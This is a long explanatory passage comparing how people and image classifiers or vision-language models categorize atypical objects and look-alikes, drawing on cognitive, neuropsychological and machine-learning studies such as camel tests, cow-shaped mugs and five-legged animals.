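Some rows don't add up because a few students fitted no consistent pattern. Only seven of the 110 people who judged category membership in stories that mentioned offspring gave the full pattern Rips described, in which an accident doesn't change an animal's kind and a young animal already belongs to the kind it will grow into.

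The replication considerably weakens Rips's result, but it doesn't show that most people classify animals by appearance. The stories changed the animals' behaviour as well as their appearance, and many students took this as a sign that something inside had changed too. One said that the ability to make a web is the key to being a spider. Of the twelve students in the first experiment who said that accidents change an animal's kind, ten gave at least some reasons beyond appearance and behaviour. These ten could have used their knowledge of biology and still reached a different answer from Rips.

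Hampton told people about the offspring of two zebras that grew up on a special experimental diet and now looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third agreed that it was really a zebra. Most people let looks and behaviour outweigh parentage, even though parentage is about as good a criterion as there is for being a zebra.

### Sweaters, boats and other artifacts

Bicycles are artifacts, and the obvious candidate for an artifact's defining feature is its purpose. Rips had also found some support for this. When he described an object that looked like an umbrella but was intended by its makers as a lampshade, people tended to classify it as a lampshade.

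Malt and Johnson (1989), in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, tested the idea more thoroughly. One group described the functions of common objects, and a second group confirmed that these descriptions brought the right objects to mind. For 12 categories, Malt and Johnson then described things that had the normal function but strange physical features. The strange sweater was made of rubber, with buckles across the back and sleeves ending in gloves, but people wore it over a shirt for extra warmth. Forty people rated whether each thing belonged to its category, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely).

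Ordinary versions averaged 6.58 and strange ones 4.35. In five of the 12 categories, the strange version scored below 4, the point labelled "can't decide", so having the right function was not enough.

In their second experiment, Malt and Johnson kept the normal appearance and changed the function. All the boats were wedge-shaped, with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides. An ordinary boat carried people over water for work or recreation, while the other versions had different purposes. Ordinary items averaged 6.54 among the 56 participants.

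| Purpose of the boat-like thing | Mean rating for this type of change, over all 12 categories | Categories rated above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| To hold dangerous criminals or exiles offshore | 5.17 | 11 |
| To shelter and transport marine animals returning to the wild | 4.67 | 9 |
| To collect samples of marine life automatically, with nobody allowed on board | 4.14 | 7 |

The last type of change explicitly ruled out the normal function, yet on average more than half of the items still counted as members. Having the usual function is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for belonging to an artifact category.

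One could object that Malt and Johnson described the functions too narrowly. If a boat is for holding anything above water, the sampling machine does have a boat's function. They reply that this function also covers rafts and life preservers, so it can't define a boat. Similarly, a broad function for "vehicle", such as moving people from one place to another without much effort on their part, also applies to escalators.

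The definition of a cyclist has the same problem. It includes the wheelchair user, much as a definition by function includes the rubber garment that does a sweater's job without quite being a sweater. It also excludes the electric-bicycle rider, much as a definition by function excludes the boat that carries nobody. Malt and Johnson leave open whether another kind of defining core exists, but they show that a program checking only for function would often classify ordinary objects differently from the way people do.

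These odd cases could give a misleading picture of everyday categories, so Hampton reanalyzed the 540 pairs of items and categories from the 1978 experiment on natural categories, comparing how typical each item seemed with how many people accepted it as a member. For sports, membership followed typicality almost perfectly, with a clear threshold above which people said yes. For fish, many items were accepted either more often or less often than their typicality would predict. An animal can evidently seem fish-like without people counting it as a fish, or be counted as a fish without seeming like one, but typicality is a good guide to membership in some categories.

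People don't apply their own categories very consistently either. Hampton found that people agreed that school furniture is furniture and that a blackboard is school furniture, but denied that a blackboard is furniture. In another experiment, 80 percent of one group called tree houses buildings, while everyone in a second group accepted them as dwellings that are not buildings. People who applied a fixed list of conditions wouldn't answer this way. The results roughly fit the idea that people judge resemblance afresh each time, and that the wording of the question changes which features they have in mind.

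### Losing knowledge but not sight

The participants in these experiments had normal knowledge, and most judged written descriptions, so their eyesight played little part. Patients with semantic dementia provide a different kind of test. The front parts of both temporal lobes gradually waste away, and patients lose their knowledge of what things are. They have trouble naming pictures, matching pictures to words, sorting objects into categories and showing how to use them. But their speech stays fluent and grammatical apart from the missing words. Until late in the disease, they also usually do well on tests of vision, such as matching photographs of the same object from different angles.

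Rogers, Hodges and colleagues (2003), in *Object recognition under semantic impairment*, explain that patients with semantic impairment can copy a picture of an animal while it is in front of them. When they draw it from memory ten seconds later, they may leave out a cow's horns and udder or give a seal four legs. Poor eyesight or clumsy drawing can't be the reason, because they can still copy the Rey figure, a complicated meaningless drawing. They lose the features that distinguish one animal from others but tend to keep those that most animals share.

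But researchers did not know whether such patients could still recognize objects. Psychologists often test this with an object-decision task, in which a person looks at drawings and says which ones show real things. The rest show chimeras, which combine parts of different things, such as a turtle's body with a snake's head and neck. An earlier patient, J.B., had difficulty retrieving knowledge about objects he saw but scored in the normal range on such a test. Researchers concluded from cases like his that the brain recognizes objects with a store of shapes that works independently of knowledge about what the objects are.

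Rogers and colleagues suspected that patients could score well on the tests by accepting whatever looked like an ordinary animal, because most of the real animals looked typical and most of the chimeras looked strange. They therefore drew 32 pairs of animals, each with a real animal and an altered version of it. In 16 pairs the real animal looked more typical, as with a normal donkey beside a donkey with a hump. In the other 16 the altered version looked more typical, as with a camel without a hump beside a real camel. The experimenter pointed to the difference without naming the animal or the part, and asked which animal was real.

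Fifteen healthy people, similar to the patients in age and education, made no mistakes when the real animal looked more typical than the altered one, and each got at least 14 of 16 right when it looked less typical. All their mistakes were on the raccoon and the gorilla. The 20 patients did significantly worse when the altered animal looked more typical, and the gap remained when the researchers left out those two animals. One badly affected patient, P.D., matched only 17 of 64 words to the right picture, but chose the real animal in 13 of the 16 pairs where it looked more typical. In the other 16 pairs, P.D. scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing. J.C., a milder case, matched 56 of the 64 words correctly but chose the real animal in only 10 of the 16 pairs where it looked less typical.

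The patients made both kinds of error at once. They accepted a look-alike, the camel without a hump, and rejected an atypical animal, the real camel.

The researchers also gave 13 of the patients a standard object-decision test. The more severely affected ones scored 56 to 69 percent (all ranges here are 95 percent confidence intervals). On the new test, the same patients scored 81 to 91 percent when the real animal looked more typical and 42 to 67 percent when it didn't. Their recognition would therefore seem nearly normal or entirely absent, depending on which drawings were chosen.

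A separate analysis of 44 drawings from the standard test shows how this happens. Four severely affected patients accepted nearly all the typical-looking animals, whether real or not, and more or less guessed about the strange ones. Consider a test with equal numbers of real animals and chimeras, in which 90 percent of the real animals and 10 percent of the chimeras look typical. A patient who accepted every typical-looking animal and guessed about the rest would get 95 percent of the real animals and 45 percent of the chimeras right, for a score of 70 percent. If half of each group looked typical, the score would fall to 50 percent. On the first test, the patient would seem able to tell real animals from false ones, despite judging only typicality.

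Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004), in *Natural selection*, found the same preference with words. Patients chose between a real word and a made-up one, and did much better when the real word had the more typical letter combinations. Familiarity with the words and objects and the severity of the disease also affected their success.

Rogers and colleagues compared patients' scores across many tasks to test whether the disease damages two separate systems, one for recognizing shapes and one for knowing what things are. Scores on the standard object-decision test correlated at 0.88 and 0.93 with two tests of knowledge that used only words, which is as high as the correlations between different tests of recognition. Its correlations with tests of basic vision were much lower. These results make two separate systems less likely, but each correlation comes from only 10 to 20 patients, and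 one disease could damage two neighbouring systems at nearly the same rate.

The patients are good evidence that recognizing unusual members of a category takes knowledge that recognizing typical ones does not. But the knowledge here is that camels have humps, and a hump is a visual feature. A network would learn this too from enough labelled pictures of camels. The patients resemble a classifier trained on many animals but very few camels. They aren't evidence that recognizing a camel requires knowing anything about camels beyond their appearance.

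A patient can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. J.G., who did better than expected on the unusual animals, correctly chose a cow with an udder over one without, but remarked that it must be male. She also wrongly took a horse with an udder to be real, and said much the same about it.

### The same test with children

Children know less than adults but have no disease, so testing them avoids the problem of damaged brains. Jensen, Simmering and Rogers, in *From General to Specific*, gave three- and five-year-olds a version of the camel test. The children got two drawings on cards and put the real animal in a "Real" box and the other in a "Silly" box. They then named the animals, and the researchers counted only the trials on which a child gave the correct name.

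The children chose correctly 81 percent of the time when the real animal looked more typical and 73 percent of the time when the altered one did. The patients showed a difference in the same direction. Unfamiliarity with the animals can't explain the children's difference, since they could name them. But the difference was small, and even at 73 percent the children were well above chance, whereas the severely affected patients weren't reliably above it. The five-year-olds did about as well overall as the three-year-olds (78 and 77 percent), which is a little surprising if growing knowledge helps.

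Jensen and colleagues mention another possible explanation. A child who looks only at the hump may forget the rest of the animal and choose the part that most animals have. The researchers planned an experiment with animals that differ only in colour, so that there would be no separate parts to combine. Until an experiment distinguishes the two explanations, the children's results add only modest support to the conclusion from the patients.

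### Learning what an unfamiliar object is

A more direct way to test the effect of knowledge is to teach people something about objects and see whether they then recognize them differently. Cheung and Gauthier (2014), in *Visual appearance interacts with conceptual knowledge in object recognition*, did this with Greebles, computer-generated objects that people don't see outside a laboratory. Half of the 48 Greebles were symmetrical with smooth parts and organic textures, a bit like animals. The other half were asymmetrical, sharp-edged and metallic, more like tools.

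Before any training, 24 adults saw words such as "cheerful" and "affordable" on top of pictures of Greebles. They had to ignore the picture and say whether the word suited people or manufactured objects. They judged words that suited people faster when the Greeble looked like an animal, and words that suited objects faster when it looked like a tool. Seeing an unfamiliar object for the first time was apparently enough to bring some meaning to mind.

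The participants then learned three words for each of 12 Greebles. Half learned words that matched the Greebles' appearance, such as words describing people for animal-like Greebles, while the other half learned the opposite pairings. Both groups learned their words almost perfectly. Next, everyone practised telling individual Greebles apart by name, with no further mention of the words. The whole training took about nine hours over six days.

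Cheung and Gauthier measured expertise by comparing how quickly people saw that two things belonged to the same category with how quickly they saw that the two were the same individual. Beginners are faster at the first judgment, while experts such as birdwatchers are about equally fast at both. The difference in speed was smaller in the group that learned matching words than in the group that learned mismatched ones. This effect also held for Greebles that had not appeared in training, although the task required only looking. Since both groups learned the same words and saw the same objects, the advantage must have come from how well the words fit the objects.

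This is the clearest evidence here that non-visual knowledge affects visual recognition, but the effect was on speed. Matching words gave no comparable advantage in d′, which measures how well people tell same from different, corrected for their readiness to say "same". Each group had only 12 people. No Greeble looked like one kind while belonging to another, so the experiment couldn't show whether knowledge prevents errors on look-alikes.

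### What carries over to machines

Experiments with altered animals and artifacts show that people can separate how something looks from which category it belongs to, although people disagree about which should take priority when the two conflict. These experiments can't show how accurate an appearance-based classifier will be on real roads, because altered animals such as painted horses are rare there and a car doesn't have to classify them correctly.

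The stories also gave people the facts that decided the category, such as that the insect-like creature had bird-like offspring, or that the makers of an umbrella-like object intended it as a lampshade. A reasoner in a car would have to get such facts from the camera image. The experiments therefore support the claim about meaning more than the claims about information and learning.

It's also unclear how far results about animals and artifacts apply to cyclists. An animal's parentage never changes, and an artifact's intended purpose seldom does, but someone who gets off a bicycle stops being a cyclist at once, though neither the body nor the bicycle has changed. Being a cyclist depends on what the person is doing, and none of these experiments tested a category of that sort. This may make a car's task easier, because an activity is often visible in a person's posture or a few seconds of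 movement, while parentage and intended purpose are not.

A network and a patient may both accept a camel without a hump, but for different reasons. The network may have learned from too few camels, or it may rely on the texture of the coat and the desert in the background. People also learn about objects by handling them, using them and hearing about them, so if a person outperforms a network trained only on labelled photographs, the difference may be due to this wider experience rather than a special capacity for concepts.

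However, researchers can use the design of the camel test directly on machines. A comparable test of cyclist recognition would compare typical and atypical riders with look-alikes that also vary in how typical they look, and would report the scores separately.

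## Tests of image classifiers on unusual objects and look-alikes

The camel test compared typical animals with atypical ones. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison using ordinary objects that looked odd only because of the angle. They used 3D computer models of 51 kinds of object, including a violin, a stretcher and a corkscrew, to make pictures of each one upright and randomly rotated, always on an empty background. For each picture, a viewer chose between two names, so guessing would score 50 percent.

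The study tested five image networks and 24 people. Half of the people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150 milliseconds. A burst of flickering coloured squares followed each picture, which interrupts the brain's processing of it. The participants later saw the pictures again with no time limit and took two seconds on average to answer.

| Viewer | Upright objects | Objects in unusual poses |
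|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five networks, on average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

With enough time, people did as well on turned objects as on upright ones, while the networks lost more than 30 percentage points. If a network guesses at random between the two names when it fails to recognize an object, a score of 67.1 percent means that it recognized only about a third of the turned objects. The best of the five, SWAG, was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images and still fell from 100 to 70.1 percent. The networks scored between 91 and 100 percent when the objects were only 10 degrees from upright, so the artificial look of the pictures didn't cause the drop.

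The choice of pictures made the test harder for the networks. Ollikka and colleagues picked 45 of the 96 turned pictures because another network, EfficientNet, had got them wrong, and the five tested networks tended to get the same pictures wrong. The five averaged 80.0 percent on poses that EfficientNet had recognized and 54.2 percent on the rest. In an earlier study, EfficientNet failed on only 14.5 percent of random poses. If the test had included hard poses in that proportion, the five networks would have averaged about 76 percent (0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2). People would still have been far ahead, since they were right nearly every time on both sets.

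People had another advantage in the untimed test, because both names were on the screen with the picture. Someone who couldn't make out the stretcher could look again with the word "stretcher" in mind. An image network of this kind computes its scores before anyone supplies the two names. Some models that answer questions in language, and so receive the names, came close to human accuracy.

### What people gain from extra time

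At 40 milliseconds people scored about as badly as the networks, but they went wrong on different pictures. To show this, Ollikka and colleagues used a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two viewers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, they would be expected to agree by chance on a fraction p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of pictures. Two networks that are each right 67 percent of the time would agree on 56 percent of pictures by chance. If they actually agreed on 75 percent, κ would be about 0.43. The tested networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's errors.

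All five networks misclassified the stretcher as a matchstick, presumably because its thin legs resemble matches. People usually identified it correctly even when they saw it for only 40 milliseconds, because its overall structure doesn't resemble a match. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, whose outline roughly resembles a lampshade's, while the networks identified it correctly, perhaps from the fine pattern on its body. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely more on structure and networks more on details. They add that a proper test would have to vary an object's texture and structure independently.

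People may need the extra time for several reasons. The brain may be collecting more evidence from a noisy signal. After about 80 milliseconds, later stages of the visual system also start sending signals back to earlier ones. Most image networks cannot do this because they pass each image through their layers only once. Eye movements across the object and exchanges with other parts of the brain take at least 150 milliseconds to begin. Ollikka and colleagues point out that accuracy had already risen from 69.8 to 88.4 percent with 150 milliseconds of viewing, so these slower processes can explain only part of the improvement.

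This complicates the case for Salay and Czarnecki's slow reasoner. People do need more time to recognize objects from unusual views, as one would expect from the proposal, but much of the benefit of the extra time seems to come from further visual processing rather than from reasoning about what the object is. Knowledge may well account for some of the last ten points.

### How a network learns a shortcut

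A shortcut is a visual feature that accompanies a class in the training images but has no lasting connection with it. A network that relies on one does well on similar images and fails on others. A very small classifier is enough to show how this happens. It computes a score from two signals and answers Cyclist if the score is above zero:

score = a × surface + b × bicycle

The surface signal is 1 on a road and −1 on a pavement. The bicycle signal is 0.2 if someone is riding a bicycle and −0.2 if not, which is weaker because a bicycle fills less of the picture. Both weights, a and b, start at zero. After each picture, training changes each weight in proportion to the size of its signal.

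If every cyclist in the training set is on a road and every pedestrian is on a pavement, each picture raises a, the weight on the background, by five times as much as b, the weight on the person's appearance, so a stays five times b however long the training lasts. With a = 5 and b = 1, a cyclist on a road scores 5.2 and a pedestrian on a pavement scores −5.2, so the classifier gets both right. But a cyclist on a pavement scores −5 + 0.2 = −4.8, so the classifier misses them.

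Training on a million more pictures of the same sort would keep the weights in the same ratio. But a picture of a cyclist on a pavement lowers a and raises b. Since the bicycle signal is right in every picture, enough training with even a few such exceptions would make this classifier rely on the bicycle. A large network could instead memorize the exceptions one by one, as in Feldman's account of rare examples, and keep using the surface for all other pictures.

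Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found what look like real shortcuts in a large network. For each picture they examined that the network had badly misclassified, they looked up the ten training pictures that it represented most similarly. In one case, the network had classified a hammer standing upright outdoors as a shovel. All ten similar training pictures showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other hammer in the test collection was upright or outdoors. In another case, the network had wrongly answered "dishwasher", and eight of the ten similar pictures showed a clutter of dishes with no dishwasher in view. If those pictures were labelled "dishwasher", as seems likely, the network had learned from its training labels to classify cluttered dishes as a dishwasher.

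### Texture, background and abnormal objects

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) describes a well-known experiment on visual shortcuts, using images in which an object's shape suggests one class and its texture another. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters across the whole image, and was the standard design at the time. One image, made with a program that repaints one picture with the texture of another, showed a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly classify such images by shape, but ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, gave this one a 63.9 percent probability of being an Indian elephant. The next most probable classes were a lemur and a black swan.

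The network preferred texture because of its training images. When the same network was trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet repainted so that texture no longer indicated the class, it relied on shape instead. In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) give figures for an older network, AlexNet. When texture and shape conflicted, it followed texture in 57 percent of cases after ordinary training and in about 23 percent after training on the repainted pictures.

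This is encouraging for anyone who wants to fix classifiers with better data, but shape is also a visual feature, so a network that relies on shape could still fail to recognize the recumbent.

Classifiers can also use backgrounds as shortcuts. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) tested this with pictures from twenty camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by the heat or motion of passing animals. Thousands of pictures from the same camera share nearly the same background, so a network can learn which animals usually appear against each background. Classifiers trained on pictures from some locations did poorly on pictures from new ones.

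Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, reported that accuracy sometimes collapses when biologists use a classifier in a new region. They attributed this to both new backgrounds and species missing from the classifier's training data. An unfamiliar species is a different problem from an unfamiliar background, because the classifier has no label for the species. The three researchers proposed using a general detector to find the animal, then training a classifier on a modest number of labelled pictures from the new region. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the 2018 pictures, from the deserts and dry woodlands of the American southwest, alongside pictures from the African savanna to test whether a model remains accurate when the region changes.

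The surroundings helped in the invented example of cyclists printed on vans, but they cause errors with the camera traps. A wider view helps only if what the network learns from it also holds outside the training set.

Texture and background can also help classifiers recognise unusual objects. Before neural networks became the standard method, researchers collected images of abnormal cars, chairs, boats and other objects from the web and used them to test programs that had learned only from normal ones. A detector that looked for parts in their usual arrangement found almost none of the abnormal chairs and sofas. Programs that used looser statistics of edges, colours and textures did much better, though usually not as well as on normal objects. A chair shaped like a hand, for example, may still have a chair's upholstery even though it lacks the usual outline.

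### What larger networks and collections have fixed

Many errors on ImageNet disappeared as networks and training collections grew. Vasudevan and colleagues tested this on 20,000 ImageNet pictures, counting an answer as correct if it named anything that experts agreed was in the picture. ResNet-50, the network that labeled the cat an elephant, scored 84.8 percent. ViT-3B, a network with 3 billion weights that was first trained on a far larger collection, scored 97.8 percent, with about a seventh as many errors.

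They also compared ViT-3B and a second large model, Greedy Soups, with the best of the human experts who had labelled 1,000 of the pictures:

| | All classes | Living things | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human expert | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

The human expert lost mainly on living things, where ImageNet requires telling apart many breeds of dog. On objects, the expert beat Greedy Soups by only one or two pictures.

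Scale also reduced mistakes that most people would not make. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 pictures on which at least three of four strong models had made an obvious mistake. Most older networks got between 10 and 25 right, while the best recent model not used to choose the pictures got 42. Larger networks have also improved greatly on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that an earlier network had misclassified, and on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions and places. Collections chosen to defeat particular older models can exaggerate progress, since a new model may do better simply because it is different. Still, visual training has proved enough to classify most of these pictures correctly.

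Recognition of objects in unusual poses improved much less. Ollikka and colleagues found that neither the design of the five networks nor the amount of training data made much difference, even with billions of images. They contrast this with earlier findings that networks were catching up with people on blurred, recoloured or repainted pictures. Those changes mostly affect local detail, while turning an object changes the structure of the whole image.

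Developers can try to fix this with data too, by rotating each training picture on the page. According to Ollikka and colleagues, networks trained this way do well when a test picture is rotated in the same way, but still have trouble when the object itself turns in three dimensions. This is probably because rotating a photograph never reveals new parts of the object, such as the underside of a bicycle's saddle. Developers would need new photographs or 3D models to show those parts. Both are available for common objects, and these results don't rule out that enough of them would help.

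### The mistakes that remained

Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel of five review all 676 of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes. For 298 of them, the network's answer was correct, the original label was wrong, or the panel couldn't decide.

One of these answers was "taxi", which the network gave from the image alone for a yellow car with no other sign of being a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and searched the web for pictures of taxis there. The car model and number plate design matched, so the network was right.

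That left 378 real mistakes, which the panel sorted into four kinds (the numbers come from multiplying out the percentages):

| Kind of mistake | Example | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing two similar classes | Calling a wall clock a sundial | 64.0% | 242 |
| Giving an object that isn't on the list the name of a similar one that is | Calling a chinchilla a hamster | 14.3% | 54 |
| Naming something absent or quite dissimilar, often because of the surroundings | Answering "desktop computer" for a desk with only a monitor and mouse | 13.8% | 52 |
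| Missing an atypical member of a class | Calling an unusual stove a hamper | 7.9% | 30 |

The chinchilla is a look-alike from a missing class, like the BicycleRide example. The desktop computer error probably resulted from a shortcut. The stove error is the kind a classifier might make with a picture of a rider on a recumbent. This kind of error was the rarest of the four, occurring in 30 of 20,000 pictures.

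The audit counted only the atypical objects that ViT-3B missed, not the ones it recognized, so the results don't show that the network was good at atypical objects. The test pictures also came from the same collection as the training pictures, which kept unfamiliar kinds of object rare. The panel reviewed only pictures on which the network disagreed with the accepted labels, so it missed any case where the network repeated a wrong label.

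About 41 percent of ViT-3B's mistakes were major, meaning they would be obviously wrong to a person who understood the classes. Greedy Soups made only 249 mistakes, but the proportions of the four kinds did not differ significantly from ViT-3B's, and about 36 percent were still major. The better model therefore did not get rid of the obvious mistakes first. The two models also made many of their mistakes on different pictures. Before the panel reviewed its new answers, Greedy Soups had corrected 209 of ViT-3B's mistakes and apparently made 170 on pictures that ViT-3B had got right.

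The mistakes were also spread widely across the classes. Most pairs of confused classes were confused only once or twice, and no pair more than five times. Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that cleaning up or adding data for a few classes would not fix a large share of the errors. This fits Feldman's account, in which many rare kinds each contribute very little to the total error.

### Mugs that look like cows

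Salay and Czarnecki's argument implies that a classifier working from appearance should do badly on things that merely look like members of a class. Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) tested almost exactly this prediction in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy* and got an unexpected result. They used nine sets of three pictures. Each set had an animal, an ordinary object, and an object of the same kind shaped like the animal, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug.

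People arranged the 27 pictures on a screen by how similar they seemed. For two networks, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, Bracci and colleagues compared the numbers that each picture produced in the final layer. They then correlated the results from people and networks with two ideal patterns, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. The appearance pattern groups the cow mug with the cow, while the animacy pattern, which depends on whether a thing is a living animal, groups it with the ordinary mug.

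| | Match with appearance pattern | Match with animacy pattern |
|---|---|---|
| People's arrangements | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| VGG-19 | −0.04 | 0.73 |
| GoogLeNet | −0.01 | 0.55 |

Both networks grouped the cow mug with the objects and showed no sign of people's tendency to liken it to the cow. Neither network had been trained to distinguish animals from objects as such, only to sort images into a thousand narrower classes.

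Bracci and colleagues also scanned people's brains while they looked at the pictures. In the part of the visual cortex that responds to whole objects, activity matched the appearance pattern better than the animacy pattern. The cow mug produced activity more like a cow's than a mug's. This held even when people were asked whether the picture showed a living animal and had to answer "no" for the cow mug. The front part of this region distinguished look-alikes from real animals somewhat, but much less than it distinguished either from ordinary objects.

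In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) recorded electrical activity from people's scalps and found that the brain first responds to animal-shaped objects much as it does to animals. Signals reflecting what the objects really are appear later and are weaker. This timing suggests that the correct answer takes longer to form. People may therefore have something like a fast classifier and a slower check, but on these pictures their fast classifier did worse than the machines.

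Duyck and colleagues used 99 pictures and several versions of AlexNet to test possible explanations for why the networks avoided the error. One was that the networks rely on texture, and a glazed mug doesn't have the hide of a cow. Training on Stylized-ImageNet, which makes a network rely more on shape, hardly changed the result, and neither did adding feedback connections like those in the brain. Both versions still grouped animal-shaped objects with ordinary objects.

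Only training with labels that put animal-shaped objects and animals in the same class moved these objects close to the animals. Duyck and colleagues suggest that people's tendency to group the two may have a similar origin, since small children handle many toy animals and adults call them by the animals' names. Evolution is another possible explanation, since mistaking a rock for a predator is less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a rock. CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, placed animal-shaped objects about equally close to animals and to ordinary objects.

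In *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, Boger and Firestone (2026) used visual anagrams, which are pictures that look like one thing in one orientation and another when turned. This let them change whether a picture seemed to show an animal while keeping nearly all of its simpler features the same. They found that the visual system still responds to the difference, so the brain results do not show that human vision registers only simple features. The anagrams separate looking like an animal from features such as texture, whereas the cow mug looks like an animal without being one. The two findings are compatible because the visual system could detect that something looks like an animal in a fairly sophisticated way and still respond to the mug as a cow.

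Applied to cyclists, these results count against a simple contrast between machines that go by appearance and people who go by knowledge, but they do not show that classifiers can handle every look-alike. A cow mug has a handle, a rim and a glaze, which are good visual evidence that it is a mug, and the networks had trained on many objects with such features. A life-size photograph of a cyclist on a van offers far less visual evidence of what it really is. Bracci and colleagues also used only nine sets of pictures, and they compared internal representations rather than the names the networks would have given.

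### Similar answers from different features

A network could group cow mugs with mugs using only visual features, without having learned what the objects are. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) examined which features lie behind such judgments in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They used a task in which a person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. Someone shown a dog, a cat and a chair would probably pick the chair.

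They had 4.7 million such choices by people, covering 1,854 kinds of object. They simulated 20 million choices for VGG-16, a close relative of one of the networks in the cow-mug experiment, by finding the two pictures with the most similar internal numbers and picking the third. They then used a statistical method to find a small set of properties that predicted the choices, which gave 68 properties for people and 70 for the network. Two experts, who didn't know which properties came from which source, judged whether each was mainly visual (such as round or green), mainly semantic (such as related to food), or a mixture.

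When people picked the odd one out, most of the properties behind their choices were semantic. The properties behind the network's choices were more often visual or a mix of visual and semantic. Four other networks showed the same tendency, although it was weaker in CLIP. Mahner and colleagues found a larger difference between people and the network among the properties that mattered most for individual choices. People and the network often made the same choice for different reasons.

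Even when a property of the network seemed to match one of people's, the match was imperfect. For example, both had a property related to animals. People's was consistently high for animals, but the network's was very low for some animals and high for some other things, including cages and mesh. This looks like another shortcut, since photographs of animals often include cages.

People in the study judged how similar things are, which is a different task from recognizing them. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people might also rely mostly on visual features for quick recognition, and the brain scans of people looking at cow mugs suggest that they do. A network can give the right answer without semantic properties as long as its visual ones indicate the right class, which they might not for an empty cage.

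## Tests of vision-language models on images that contradict what they know

A network trained only on labelled images cannot learn much of what people know about bicycles, vans or animals. A vision-language model learns from text as well as images and can answer questions about a picture. Its training has probably included the facts that a recumbent is a kind of cycle and that vans carry advertisements. If classifiers fail on atypical objects and look-alikes because they lack such knowledge, a vision-language model should fail less often. But in tests with images that contradict common knowledge, most of these models have made a different kind of error, describing what is usually there instead of what the picture shows.

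Many of these models connect an image encoder to a language model that has already been trained on a huge amount of text. The encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each one. A connecting layer converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches along with the question and produces an answer piece by piece, computing a probability for every possible next piece. After the words "a puma has", its training on text makes "four legs" very likely. If the puma in the picture has five legs, the information from the patches has to outweigh the effect of that training for the model to answer correctly.

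### Five-legged pumas and four-striped logos

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested models on images that contradict what they know. The researchers had an image generator draw well-known animals from the side and then add one leg to each. They checked the results by hand and kept 68 five-legged mammals and 23 three-legged birds. They also added a stripe to the Adidas logo, changed the number of stars or stripes on national flags, removed or replaced a piece on a chessboard, and added or removed a row or column on boards such as Sudoku. The full test also included optical illusions and patterned grids, and had 1,392 images, counting three sizes of each picture.

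WHOOPS!, a 2023 benchmark by Bitton-Guetta and colleagues, had already used synthetic images that break common sense. Some earlier tests asked questions such as "Does the car have square wheels?", which could mislead a model whatever the image showed. Vo and colleagues instead asked neutral questions, such as how many legs an animal has.

They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five scored 100 percent on 66 unaltered pictures, so they could recognize the subjects and give the usual counts. On the main test they did far worse:

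| Task | Mean accuracy | Answers that match the expected wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legs of animals | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Parts of logos | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Odd cell in a patterned grid | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Mean of the seven tasks | 17.05% | 75.70% |

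Mean accuracy is 11.4 percent without the illusions. They raise the mean because half of them were unaltered and a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. With the illusions included, an average of 82.95 percent of answers were wrong and 75.70 percent were the expected wrong answer, so about nine in ten errors matched prior knowledge or, in the grids, the surrounding pattern.

Tripling the width of the images raised accuracy only from 15.43 percent to 18.28 percent. The errors were also stable across repeated runs. Over five runs, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each gave their most frequent answer about 93 percent of the time. The two models rated their confidence at 91 percent on average, so a low rating would rarely have flagged a mistake.

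People could see the extra legs if they had time to look. Among 78 volunteers, those who saw each animal for two seconds answered correctly for 93.75 percent of the altered pictures, while those who saw it for 0.2 seconds did so for only about half. The volunteers chose from a list of answers and the models did not, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap between them is far too large for this difference to explain. The drop at 0.2 seconds suggests that people make some of the same errors as the models when they only glance at a picture.

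The optical illusions included look-alikes with a different correct answer. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles seem unequal because of the circles around them. The researchers also drew versions in which the two circles really are unequal. A model that relies on the well-known answer will call the circles equal in both. GPT-4.1 scored 92.17 percent on the original illusions and 5.05 percent on the altered ones, and three other models showed the same pattern, so a good score on famous illusions is poor evidence that a model can compare two circles. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the exception, scoring 42.68 percent on the originals and 65.91 percent on the altered versions.

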